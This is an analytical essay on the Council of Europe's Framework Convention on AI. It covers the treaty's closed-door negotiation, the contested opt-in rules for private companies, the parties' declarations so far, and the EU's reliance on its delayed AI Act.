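# The Council of Europe's AI treaty and its rules on private companies and national security

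## How the treaty was made and what it requires

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a Council of Europe treaty and the first binding international agreement on AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Governments that ratify it promise to keep activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But they may choose how to deal with risks from private companies, and they don't have to apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security. Negotiators disagreed on both points, largely in closed sessions.

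The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, is an organisation of 46 European states that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, though all 27 EU countries are members. Its committees draft treaties, and the Committee of Ministers (the members' foreign ministers or their deputies) adopts the text. The Council cannot pass laws for its members, so each government decides whether to join a treaty. Signing only expresses an intention to join. A state becomes a party when it ratifies the treaty by depositing its formal consent with the organisation's Secretary General, and it is bound once the treaty is in force. Countries outside Europe can also join many of these treaties. In *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Rotenberg (2025) counts 76 parties to the organisation's Convention on Cybercrime, and nine non-members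 among the parties to its 1981 data-protection treaty.

### From feasibility study to signature

In May 2019 the Committee of Ministers called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and that September it set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to carry it out. Member states made CAHAI's decisions, while other governments, international bodies, companies, academics and campaign groups could speak, submit papers and join working groups.

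CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in December 2020. It concluded that existing rules did not give enough legal certainty or trust, according to a summary in Inside Privacy's *The Council of Europe Publishes Feasibility Study on Developing a Legal Instrument*. CAHAI could recommend amending older treaties, for instance by adding a protocol on AI to the European Convention on Human Rights, or writing a new treaty, which could be an ordinary convention or a framework convention. An ordinary convention imposes concrete obligations and gives rights to people or companies. A framework convention sets broad binding principles and leaves each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. Framework conventions are the exception among the Council of Europe's treaties, but Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the advantages that CAHAI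 saw in using one for AI: it would avoid detailed obligations that might be premature, make states more willing to bind themselves, and avoid rigid rules that might obstruct innovation. The argument about states' willingness has little to do with AI as such, and it came up again at every later stage of the talks.

A public consultation between March and May 2021 drew 260 responses. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reports that most favoured a binding instrument, but respondents disagreed over whether to regulate companies directly and how strong the monitoring should be. A smaller group, mainly companies and technical bodies, worried that uniform rules would stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. Some in this group thought voluntary self-regulation could replace binding measures.

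CAHAI finished its work that December with a paper called "Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence" (Council of Europe, 2021). The committee recommended a binding "transversal" instrument, meaning one that covers AI across all sectors, and advised drafting it so that states outside the region could join easily. It left national security and "dual use" systems, which have both civil and military applications, for the negotiators to consider.

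Those negotiators sat in a new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which took over in January 2022 under a Swiss ambassador, Thomas Schneider. He circulated a first text, the "zero draft", that summer, but the work then slowed. The European Commission was still steering the AI Act, the EU's own AI regulation, through the legislature and did not want a treaty to get in the way. In August it wrote to EU governments telling them to hold back from the talks, according to press reports that the civil-liberties group Statewatch collected in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission received its own negotiating mandate in November 2022, and Hoxtell dates the start of serious bargaining to spring 2023.

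From then on, the public could follow the text through published drafts. The CAI released a revised zero draft in early 2023 and a consolidated working draft in July, after the first reading. On 18 December, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft recording the results of the second reading. Negotiators agreed the final version in March 2024, at the committee's tenth plenary, and the Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May. Nine states and the EU signed it in Vilnius. The states were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom and the United States.

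### Who took part and who drafted

All 46 member states had seats and votes in the CAI. The European Commission represented the EU. Eleven non-member states and 68 representatives of civil society and industry joined as observers, without a vote. The observer states were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. China and India were absent, and so was Russia, which had belonged to the Council of Europe in CAHAI's early days but lost its membership after invading Ukraine. Hoxtell's interviewees say the Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote.

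At its second plenary, in September 2022, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) set up a drafting group and limited it to potential parties to the treaty. The United States, an observer, could therefore help write the text, while campaign groups and companies that were also observers were excluded. Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to the chair to object. They asked for seats in the group or, failing that, permission to attend without speaking. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January plenary records that four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision.

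Schneider defended the arrangement there. He argued that civil society had already shaped CAHAI's papers, and that involving outsiders in a treaty did not mean opening every discussion to them. In exchange, he offered to hold a plenary before and after each drafting session. Within days of the session, everyone would get the new text with reasons for the changes, and could propose amendments.

Accounts differ on how the exclusion came about. Statewatch quotes a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States had asked for closed drafting so that countries' positions would not become public. According to Euractiv's anonymous sources, the September plenary never formally decided the matter, but the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded a decision in the minutes anyway. The official report treats the September decision as a fact, though it also notes that the CAI adopted the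 September minutes "as amended", without explaining the amendment. The voting members knew of the objection in January and left the arrangement in place.

In Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (2023), Merve Hickok, Marc Rotenberg and Karine Caunes argued that excluding civil society conflicted with the CAI's terms of reference and with CAHAI's practice, under which civil society had attended every meeting. They thought the Council of Europe was following the bad precedent of its cybercrime treaty, a police-cooperation instrument drafted behind closed doors. The Council had let civil society help shape the recent update of its data-protection treaty, which is much closer in subject to AI and human rights. The three were not neutral, since Rotenberg founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of the six organisations behind the letter. But Hoxtell,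 who was not part of the dispute, also concludes that the exclusion went against the terms of reference.

Governments gave Hoxtell three reasons for drafting the treaty without civil society in the room: leaked positions had complicated the bargaining, officials would speak more candidly among themselves, and a smaller group would work faster. The first two are plausible but impossible to test. In January 2023, officials still expected the talks to end that September. The group finished about six months later than that, though nobody can say how long open drafting would have taken. The European Commission had at first preferred to let civil society in, but gave way when some EU governments sided with Britain and the United States.

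The promised procedure worked less well in practice than it sounded. Documents from the drafting group were confidential, so organisations could not consult their own members about them, and the timetable left little time to comment. Their representatives often repeated written points aloud in plenary to make sure someone had noticed them. Hoxtell still credits them with securing the duty to assess impacts on human rights, now in Article 16, and language on environmental assessments in the Explanatory Report, the official commentary adopted with the Convention. A government negotiator also told Hoxtell that their arguments had shifted negotiating positions.

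### What the evidence on the talks consists of

The same confidentiality limits what is known about who wanted which provisions. Stoyanova reviewed the public papers of all ten plenaries and found nothing on individual states' positions. The published drafts show what changed and when, but not who requested the changes.

The best documentary source on governments' views is the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted paper from September 2022 that was leaked and published by Statewatch. It contains comments from seven member states (Andorra, Azerbaijan, Malta, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom) and from Japan, and submissions from Microsoft, IBM, human-rights bodies and campaign groups. Türkiye found the zero draft too general and wanted CAHAI's more detailed work put back, while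 Japan listed sixteen provisions as too ambitious. Sweden asked whether anyone had analysed the administrative burden of the proposed risk assessments, and Malta thought the rules should target harmful activities whether or not they involved AI.

The compilation is useful but limited. It contains no comments from the United States. Only two EU governments appear in it, which is consistent with the Commission's letter of the previous month. The British comments were "initial official-level views" that civil servants wrote while the country was between governments. Everything in the compilation was written at least six months before the substantive negotiations.

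Accounts of that later period rest on press reports, often with unnamed sources, and on seven interviews that Hoxtell held in July and August 2025, more than a year after the text was final. The interviewees were one government negotiator, two members of the CAI's bureau, one European Commission official, one AI expert, and one person each from civil society and the private sector. Much of what Hoxtell reports about American thinking comes from the government negotiator, whose country the report does not name, or from people who negotiated with the Americans. The broad outline of the talks is probably right, since the interviews, press reports and drafts agree on it, but claims about motives should be treated with more caution.

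### The general duties

Chapters II to VI of the Convention set out what parties must do. They apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, each party files a declaration on how it will proceed. The Convention's broad definition of an AI system comes from the OECD and covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

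Most of the duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards a particular end. The Explanatory Report (Council of Europe, 2024) explains that "maintain" allows a party to rely on laws it already has, and that administrative measures, non-binding guidance or court rulings can also count. The report is a guide to the text, not an authoritative interpretation of it. It also says that the Convention creates no new human rights and only helps to apply existing ones to AI.

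Chapter II requires parties to keep AI activities consistent with their human-rights obligations and to protect elections, courts and public debate from misuse of the technology. Chapter III lists seven principles:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
- transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content
- accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts
- equality and non-discrimination
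- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation, which amounts to an invitation to set up supervised test environments

Chapter IV, on remedies, is more specific. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to decide who loses a benefit. If the system could significantly affect human rights, the party must ensure that it is documented and that the record goes to the bodies entitled to see it and, where appropriate, to the claimant. The record must contain enough information for the claimant to contest the decision, and the claimant must be able to complain to an authority. However, the party owes remedies only so far as its other international obligations already require them. The rule on notice is weaker. A party "shall seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system.

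Article 16, the only article in Chapter V, requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must match the severity and probability of the harm, continue throughout a system's life, and include monitoring and written records. Where appropriate, they must also include testing before first use and take into account the views of the people whose rights are at stake. Chapter VI adds duties concerning children, people with disabilities, public consultation and digital skills.

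The zero draft had an article on prohibited practices that banned certain kinds of social scoring, the rating of people to decide their access to essential services. The final Convention bans no specific practices. Article 16 instead requires each party to assess the need for a ban or moratorium on uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A method for assessing risks, once an appendix to the treaty, became a separate, voluntary tool called HUDERIA, which the CAI published in November 2024.

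Stoyanova accepts that negotiators lowered the level of concrete protection, but denies that abstract duties have to be weak. Parties must carry them out consistently with human-rights law, and the European Court of Human Rights regularly draws on other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets its own. Its judgments could therefore make the Convention's vague principles more precise. This seems right for Europe, but it helps much less with a party such as Japan, which is not subject to a comparable court. There, the national government will mostly decide what the duties require.

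### Follow-up and entry into force

Enforcement is largely domestic. Each party must have at least one independent body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance. The Convention also provides for a Conference of the Parties, where their representatives meet periodically. Each party reports to the Conference within two years of joining and at intervals after that. The Conference can recommend interpretations, consider amendments, hold public hearings and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot fine a party or order it to do anything.

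Parties to the Convention are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and cannot take one another to court under it. A version of this clause in the leaked 2022 comments mentioned arbitration and the International Court of Justice as options the parties to a dispute could agree to use, but the final text names neither. The closest thing to a penalty is a power to restrict the participation of a state that has left the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the Council's statute. The Conference will write its own rules of procedure, by consensus, in the first year after entry into force. It will also decide what the reports must contain, so the earliest parties will have the most say in how demanding they are.

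None of this machinery exists yet because the Convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, so if the last required ratification arrived on 10 January, it would take effect on 1 May. Countries that took no part in the negotiations can join only after that, and only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

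The Dutch Treaty Database's entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification in October 2026. The signatories were 15 Council of Europe member states, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. (Rotenberg's figure of 37, for January 2025, is higher because it counts the 27 EU countries individually.) The one ratification was by the EU, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced from a ministerial session in Chișinău on 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states. By October, none of the 15 member states that had signed had ratified.

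## The dispute over covering private companies

Article 4 of the Convention's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), committed parties to apply the treaty to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". Less than two years later, negotiators agreed a text that applies in full only to public bodies and those acting for them. The United States wanted that limit and the European Commission opposed it. Several EU governments cared more about getting as many countries as possible to sign.

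### How the drafts changed

The zero draft defined three roles. A provider developed an AI system, or had one developed, to put it into service. A user ran a system in its own name or under its own authority. A subject was anyone whose rights or interests the resulting decisions affected. If a bank scored loan applicants with a model it had bought, the bank would have been a user, the model's supplier a provider and each applicant a subject.

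The drafters used these roles to assign specific duties. Parties had to require providers and users of systems that posed significant risks to take preventive measures and keep records. Where appropriate, providers or users also had to explain decisions in plain language, and subjects had a right to human review. Public bodies faced extra requirements, such as checking before deployment that a system was necessary and proportionate. Stoyanova describes this as direct regulation of private actors. Companies' duties would still have come from national law, but governments would have had to impose them.

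In January 2023, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) kept the three roles and the phrase about public and private actors, but moved most of governments' own duties into a separate chapter. For services such as health, housing, employment and finance, parties would have had to hold companies to the human-rights rules that already applied to them and give them guidance on preventing harm.

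The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made a larger change that July. Its article on scope covered any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and no longer mentioned who ran the system. The draft also dropped the three roles, the article on providers' and users' obligations, and the right to human review.

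Stoyanova treats this as the point where direct regulation of companies ended. But the July wording did not by itself exempt anyone, since a recruitment firm's software can interfere with human rights as easily as a ministry's. An asterisk marked the article as a proposal by the chair and secretariat that the committee had not yet discussed. The article left open how the treaty would treat companies, a question on which the Americans had already made a proposal.

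### The opt-in and opt-out models

The United States presented an opt-in proposal at a plenary about a week before Luca Bertuzzi of Euractiv quoted it in *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023). By default, the treaty would cover only AI that a government, or others acting on its behalf, designed, developed or used. A state could extend the treaty to other companies by filing a declaration when it signed, when it ratified or at any later time, and could decide how far the treaty would reach.

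Under the opt-out model, the treaty would cover companies as soon as it bound a state, unless the government declared them exempt. According to the National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?*, the Commission's stricter version allowed exemptions only from certain obligations and only for a limited time.

A government could have avoided regulating its companies under either model, at least for a while, but under the opt-out model it would have had to announce publicly that it was doing so. Bertuzzi noted that opting in was unusual for a treaty and would spare governments considerable embarrassment.

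Bertuzzi named Britain, Canada and Israel as supporters of the American effort to limit the treaty to public bodies. Japan had joined them by January 2024. Of the five, only Britain had a vote in the committee. The others had leverage because European governments valued their signatures. An anonymous source told Bertuzzi that the secretariat had also been accommodating because the Council of Europe hoped Washington would pay for outreach on the AI treaty, as it did for the cybercrime convention. Nobody has confirmed this publicly.

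### What Washington and Brussels wanted

Hoxtell's interviewees trace the American position to domestic law. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could act only through executive orders and other powers under existing statutes. Its 2023 order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. Contractors were easier to include, because Congress had already let the executive set terms for companies working for the government. The American proposal closely matched these limits. Partly with China in mind, US officials also hoped the treaty would help democracies agree on how governments should use AI, and rules for the public sector alone could serve that purpose.

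These constraints explain why the administration could not promise to regulate companies, but they don't fully explain why it rejected the opt-out model, since a permanent exemption would have left it just as free. One likely reason is that the Commission's exemptions would have expired, and no president could guarantee that Congress would legislate by then. Another is the embarrassment Bertuzzi described. Hoxtell also thinks Washington valued being able to sign without openly exempting companies from a human-rights treaty.

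The Commission argued that AI could threaten rights no matter who deployed it, so a treaty aimed only at the public sector would be too narrow. It wanted the treaty to establish that companies had responsibilities too, even if each state could decide how to enforce them. The opt-out model also fitted the AI Act, which binds both companies and public bodies.

But some EU countries did not fully support the Commission. Germany, France, Spain, Czechia, Estonia, Ireland, Hungary and Romania put wide participation ahead of an ambitious text. The AI Act would bind companies in their countries anyway, and EU officials expected compliance with it to satisfy the treaty. A weaker Convention therefore meant little loss of protection for people in the EU. People in the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, and in the observer states, had no guarantee of similar protection.

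### Why companies said little

Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Telefónica and the International Chamber of Commerce were among the private-sector participants in the talks. They wanted a narrow definition of AI in line with the OECD's, consistency with existing rules, and duties that varied with a company's role in developing or using a system. Hoxtell found that most governments were already inclined towards similar positions. American companies expected no new regulation to follow directly from the treaty, and European companies faced the AI Act regardless of the treaty's outcome. Business attendance at plenaries dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

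Trade associations were more outspoken in Washington. On 24 January 2024, SIIA (2024), which represents software and information companies, wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken with Chamber of Progress and the Developers Alliance. They urged him to keep binding rules for private industry out of the treaty. They said that American legislators should decide these questions, and that state legislatures alone were considering over 170 AI bills. They also argued that treaty obligations could clash with the voluntary commitments leading AI companies had made to the White House, and they feared that European governments would use the treaty to single out American firms. They pointed to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on large "gatekeeper" platforms. Five of the six companies on the Commission's list of gatekeepers were American.

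The associations exaggerated when they said the treaty would hand regulatory authority to an unelected European body. The United States would have had to ratify it first, and even then no treaty body could have given it orders. Their letter also came more than seven months after the American opt-in proposal, so it can't have inspired that proposal. Still, companies' silence in Strasbourg is weak evidence that they didn't care about the outcome, because they had other ways to reach the American negotiators.

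### The campaign for equal coverage

The associations wrote during a plenary that ended in stalemate. The United States and its allies had threatened not to sign a treaty that covered companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The Commission offered its opt-out as a concession, but Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reports that the meeting reached no decision on it.

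Campaigners published an open letter to the negotiators the same week. The DARE network's *Open letter to Council of Europe’s AI Convention negotiators* lists four initiators, which are the Center for AI and Digital Policy, AlgorithmWatch, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Conference of INGOs, which represents non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe. More than 30 organisations supported the first version, and over 90 supported the letter when the campaigners reissued it on 5 March, days before the final plenary. The signatories of ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) include Access Now, Reporters Without Borders, the European Broadcasting Union, a federation of public-service unions, and academics such as Joanna Bryson and Sandra Wachter.

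They asked governments to cover the public and private sectors equally. They argued that private companies supply most AI systems and often use them too, so a treaty that let states leave companies out would do little for people exposed to biased or manipulative systems and would be a "blank check" for Big Tech. In AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe’s Convention on AI* (2024), Angela Müller, who ran the group's Swiss branch, added that such a treaty would be a dangerous signal from an organisation that was supposed to be Europe's human-rights watchdog. In January, Müller and Vieth-Ditlmann's *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation* quoted AlgorithmWatch's director, Matthias Spielkamp, as saying that Big Tech's lobbying spending was very likely one reason why tough promises disappeared during negotiations. He gave no evidence specific to the treaty.

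Some official bodies had similar objections. The EU's data protection supervisor called the treaty a missed opportunity and thought limiting it to public organisations contradicted its "transversal" purpose, according to CADE's *EU data watchdog expresses concerns over Council of Europe’s AI treaty*. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, later welcomed the finished text but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally.

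Campaigners in Canada wrote a parallel letter to their own government, whose delegation was reportedly pushing to remove safeguards for private-sector AI. The letter went to five ministers, including those for industry, justice and foreign affairs, with copies to privacy commissioners and opposition leaders. According to CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs*, the campaigners said that exempting the private sector would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, contradict Canada's support for human-centred AI in other forums, and put data-transfer arrangements with the EU at risk. The first claim looks weak, because the Charter binds governments and not private companies. The charge of inconsistency was harder to answer, since Canada was considering a bill on consumer privacy and AI at the time.

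The campaigners were surely right that a treaty on AI and human rights misses much of its subject if it ignores companies, but the talk of a "free pass" went too far. Leaving companies out of a treaty doesn't repeal the laws that already apply to them, and Stoyanova notes that European human-rights law can already apply to private actors indirectly, through the duties it places on states. The open letter also did not address the choice negotiators faced, which was whether a stronger treaty would be worth having if the United States and its allies stayed out.

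Schneider, the committee's chair, addressed that choice in a 2024 essay that Hoxtell quotes. He argued that AI governance had to be binding, but flexible enough for countries to adapt the obligations to their own legal systems. The case for wide membership is fairly strong for the EU. A strict treaty confined to Europe would have added little to the EU's AI Act, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, would have taken on no commitments.

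This argument is weaker for the rest of Europe. Switzerland, Ukraine or Serbia could have joined a strict treaty without the United States, and would then have had to regulate American companies operating on their territory. The value of the concession therefore depended on what the United States and its allies would do at home in return.

### The compromise of March 2024

The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft, published before the January plenary, already contained the elements of a deal in its three options. Option A kept the July wording, which did not distinguish between governments and companies. Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and had parties "take appropriate steps" on private entities. Option C covered everyone in principle, but called for "all appropriate measures, including legislation" for the public sector and steps to address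 risks "progressively" for the private sector. None of the three included the American proposal to leave companies out unless a state declared otherwise.

The text agreed at the final plenary, which opened on 11 March, resembles Option B. It fully covers public authorities and their contractors. For other companies, a separate clause requires each party to "address risks and impacts", wording close to Option C's. Each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice later.

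Hoxtell and the National Law Review both call this a victory for the opt-in model, and they are right about the default, since no party has to apply the treaty's principles to companies unless it chooses to. The United States could sign without passing new legislation or declaring an exemption, as could Britain, Canada and Japan. But the 2023 proposal would have let a government say and do nothing about companies. Because the Commission resisted, each party must do something about them and state publicly what it will do. EU governments also got the wider participation they wanted, or at least the prospect of it.

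### Whether breadth followed

The concession brought signatures from every country that had reportedly threatened to stay out. Britain, Israel and the United States signed on the day the treaty opened for signature, and the Treaty Database records that Canada and Japan followed on 11 February 2025.

Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States had not ratified the treaty by October 2026, but neither had any other state that signed it, so the delay may have little to do with these four in particular. The EU ratified 20 months after signing. By October 2026, about 20 months had passed since Canada and Japan signed, and about 25 since Britain and the United States did. Britain's delay matters more than most, because its ratification would count towards the three needed from Council of Europe member states for the treaty to take effect.

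Ratification is least likely in the United States, whose participation was the main reason for the compromise. Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely under President Trump, citing a government negotiator interviewed in July 2025. The Biden administration signed the treaty with less than five months left in office. The Trump administration then rescinded the executive order that had made the public-sector obligations easy for American negotiators to accept, and it had little reason to ratify a treaty whose scope was tailored to its predecessor's legal powers.

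There is better evidence from other countries for the broad-membership argument. Uruguay signed in September 2025, and Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea had expressed interest in becoming observers. It is unknown whether the flexibility on companies attracted any of them. So far, the push for broad membership has produced more signatories but no commitments in force, in Europe or elsewhere. The wording the Americans bargained for remains in the treaty whether or not the United States ratifies it, and any government that joins can use it.

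## What the private-sector clause requires and how parties have used it

Article 3(1)(a) of the Convention covers AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b), the private-sector clause, obliges each party to address the risks from all other private actors' AI activities, either by applying Chapters II to VI to those actors or by "taking other appropriate measures".

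### Where the public sector ends

The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report reads subparagraph (a) broadly. A public authority is any public-law body, from a supranational organisation to a municipality, or any private person exercising official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf when the authority delegates its responsibilities to the company or directs its work, for example under a contract to provide a public service. If a city paid a company to manage its housing waiting list with an AI system, the Convention would apply in full.

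Stoyanova points out that this matches the general international rules on when a state is responsible for private conduct. The European Court of Human Rights has also long held that states keep their obligations when they hand services to private bodies. But people disagree about which services are public. One possible test is whether the state has historically performed the function, which could put a private clinic under subparagraph (a) in one country but not in another. The classification matters mainly in countries that choose other measures instead of applying the chapters to everyone, because there it determines whether the chapters apply at all.

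### What parties owe for other companies

Subparagraph (b) refers to the Convention's object and purpose, and according to the Explanatory Report, each party must therefore adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures. Acknowledging that companies' AI systems carry risks isn't enough. A party doesn't necessarily need new legislation, though. Administrative and voluntary measures can be enough, so a government may meet its obligation with measures that don't bind companies.

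Governments must declare their choice when they sign or ratify, and the Secretary General sends the declaration to the other parties. The drafters expected parties that choose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of the private sector evolves, presumably towards fuller coverage, but the text doesn't require this. A government can amend its declaration at any time, so it could switch from full application to other measures as easily as the reverse.

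The Convention also sets no default for a government that ratifies without making a declaration. That government would breach its duty to declare, but its only obligation regarding companies would probably be the general duty to address risks, since nothing else in the treaty extends the chapters to them.

It is debatable how much the two choices differ. Stoyanova finds them hard to distinguish, and even a party that applies the chapters does have great latitude. Under the Explanatory Report, for example, it could use industry agreements that support self-regulation. But a party that applies the chapters to companies also accepts a checklist. Other governments can ask whether it has a complaints procedure for people harmed by a company's system, or whether its companies monitor their systems for risks. A party that chooses other measures only has to show that, taken together, they address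 the risks. The difference should become visible when parties report on their work, as they must for both subparagraphs.

### The declarations so far

By October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had filed a declaration on private actors, according to the Treaty Database. Norway filed a one-sentence declaration when it signed in September 2024, undertaking to apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors.

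Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed on 15 May 2025. Its declaration largely repeats the wording of the clause and names no law, regulator or programme, so other governments know which option Ukraine picked but not what it plans to do. The drafters wanted declarations to provide legal certainty and transparency, and this one provides little of either. It probably still meets the formal requirement, because the clause requires a party to state how it intends to proceed and offers only two options.

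The EU filed its declaration with its ratification on 15 May 2026. The EU will use the AI Act to apply the chapters to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. The declaration adds that other EU law may also apply and contribute.

The remaining 18 signatories include Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. None is late, because they can wait until they ratify.

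### What the EU's choice depends on

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the EU implements the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The Commission also argued that only the EU should become a party, because the treaty overlaps so heavily with existing EU rules that member countries no longer have the power to conclude it. None of the 27 EU countries has signed in its own name. The EU's declaration therefore determines how the private-sector clause is applied for more than half of the Council of Europe's members.

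The two texts overlap substantially but not completely. The AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk and leaves minimal-risk systems unregulated. The Convention covers any system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, although it lets parties adjust their measures to the severity and probability of harm. If a company's system falls outside the Act's categories but still affects someone's rights, the EU will have to rely on other legislation, such as its anti-discrimination and data-protection laws.

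The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but on 7 May EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them, as Bracy reported in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. Eight days later, the EU ratified the Convention with a declaration that relied on the Act.

The delay took effect on 27 July, after legislators signed the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) on 8 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment now have until 2 December 2027, 16 months longer than before. Those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

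Legislators' stated reason was that the burden on companies was heavier than expected because the technical standards that help them comply were late, as were the national authorities and procedures for checking compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

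Opinions on the postponement differ widely. The consumer organisation BEUC told Bracy that the Omnibus package rolled back key protections. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only delayed the problem. If she is right, pressure for further changes will probably return before the new deadline.

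The Convention wouldn't prevent another delay to the AI Act, because EU legislators can amend the Act without changing the declaration. But the declaration commits the EU to applying Chapters II to VI, and the Act is only how it chose to do so. If the Act didn't meet the requirements of those chapters, the EU would still be bound by them.

This could matter soon after the Convention takes effect. If the last ratification it needs arrived in January 2027, the Convention would bind the EU from May, seven months before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment or credit scoring. The EU would probably not be in breach, because the chapters allow parties to rely on existing law, and EU equality and data-protection law already applies to companies. But the EU would be relying on laws that its declaration mentions second and describes only as rules that "may" contribute.

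### One recruitment program, four employers

Suppose a firm sells software that reads CVs, scores job applicants and rejects the lowest scorers before any human sees them. The software was trained on past hiring decisions and marks down people with career gaps, many of whom are women who took time off to raise children. The Explanatory Report lists recruitment among the uses of AI that parties should consider when assessing risks to human rights. What would the Convention require once it bound the country concerned?

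The first customer is a ministry, so subparagraph (a) applies and the Convention's requirements are the same in Norway, Ukraine and the EU. Measures must protect applicants from unlawful discrimination and safeguard their data. Someone must assess the software's risks, keep records, monitor the software in use and, where appropriate, test it beforehand. If the software could significantly affect human rights, rejected applicants must have a way to complain and, where appropriate, enough information to contest the decision.

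The rule on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system would probably not help these applicants, because it concerns people who interact with a system and they only sent in a CV. The firm's work under its contract with the ministry would also fall under subparagraph (a). It is less clear whether subparagraph (a) covers the firm's earlier work on the product, before it had any public customer.

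If a supermarket chain in Norway buys the same software, Norway's declaration would commit the government to the same measures for the supermarket as for the ministry. The government might not need to pass new laws if existing law and guidance cover each measure. The Convention would not directly regulate the supermarket, and a rejected applicant would have to rely on whatever Norwegian law provided.

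A supermarket chain in Ukraine falls only under subparagraph (b). Ukraine would have to address the risk that the chain's hiring software discriminates, but the chapters would not oblige it to give applicants a record of the decision or a way to complain. A law against discrimination in employment might be enough if it covered automated hiring. Ukraine could also issue official guidance and a voluntary code for recruiters. If most employers ignored the code, the government would struggle to argue that it had addressed the risk, but the Convention does not specify how much a party must do.

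The last customer is a supermarket chain in an EU country. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs as an example of a high-risk system. Once the high-risk rules apply, rejected applicants should get more than the Convention requires. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives people significantly affected by a decision made using such a system a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to the national authority that enforces it. The Convention only requires disclosure to the person affected "where appropriate and applicable".

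Until December 2027, applicants in the EU will depend mainly on equality and data-protection law. This includes people who apply to a ministry, because the EU also uses the AI Act to implement the Convention for public bodies.

### Is the clause a loophole?

A month before the treaty's adoption, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe called the unequal coverage of public and private actors a "significant loophole" in its opinion *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Assembly thought that letting each party define its own approach would make the treaty's obligations hard to predict, and it called on all member states to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors when they ratified. The vote was 66 to none, according to *Towards the Final Adoption of the Framework Convention on AI*. The Forum on Information and Democracy made a similar appeal that May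 in *The Forum welcomes the first-ever international legally binding treaty on AI* (2024). Of the two member states that have since declared their choice, Norway followed the Assembly's advice and Ukraine did not.

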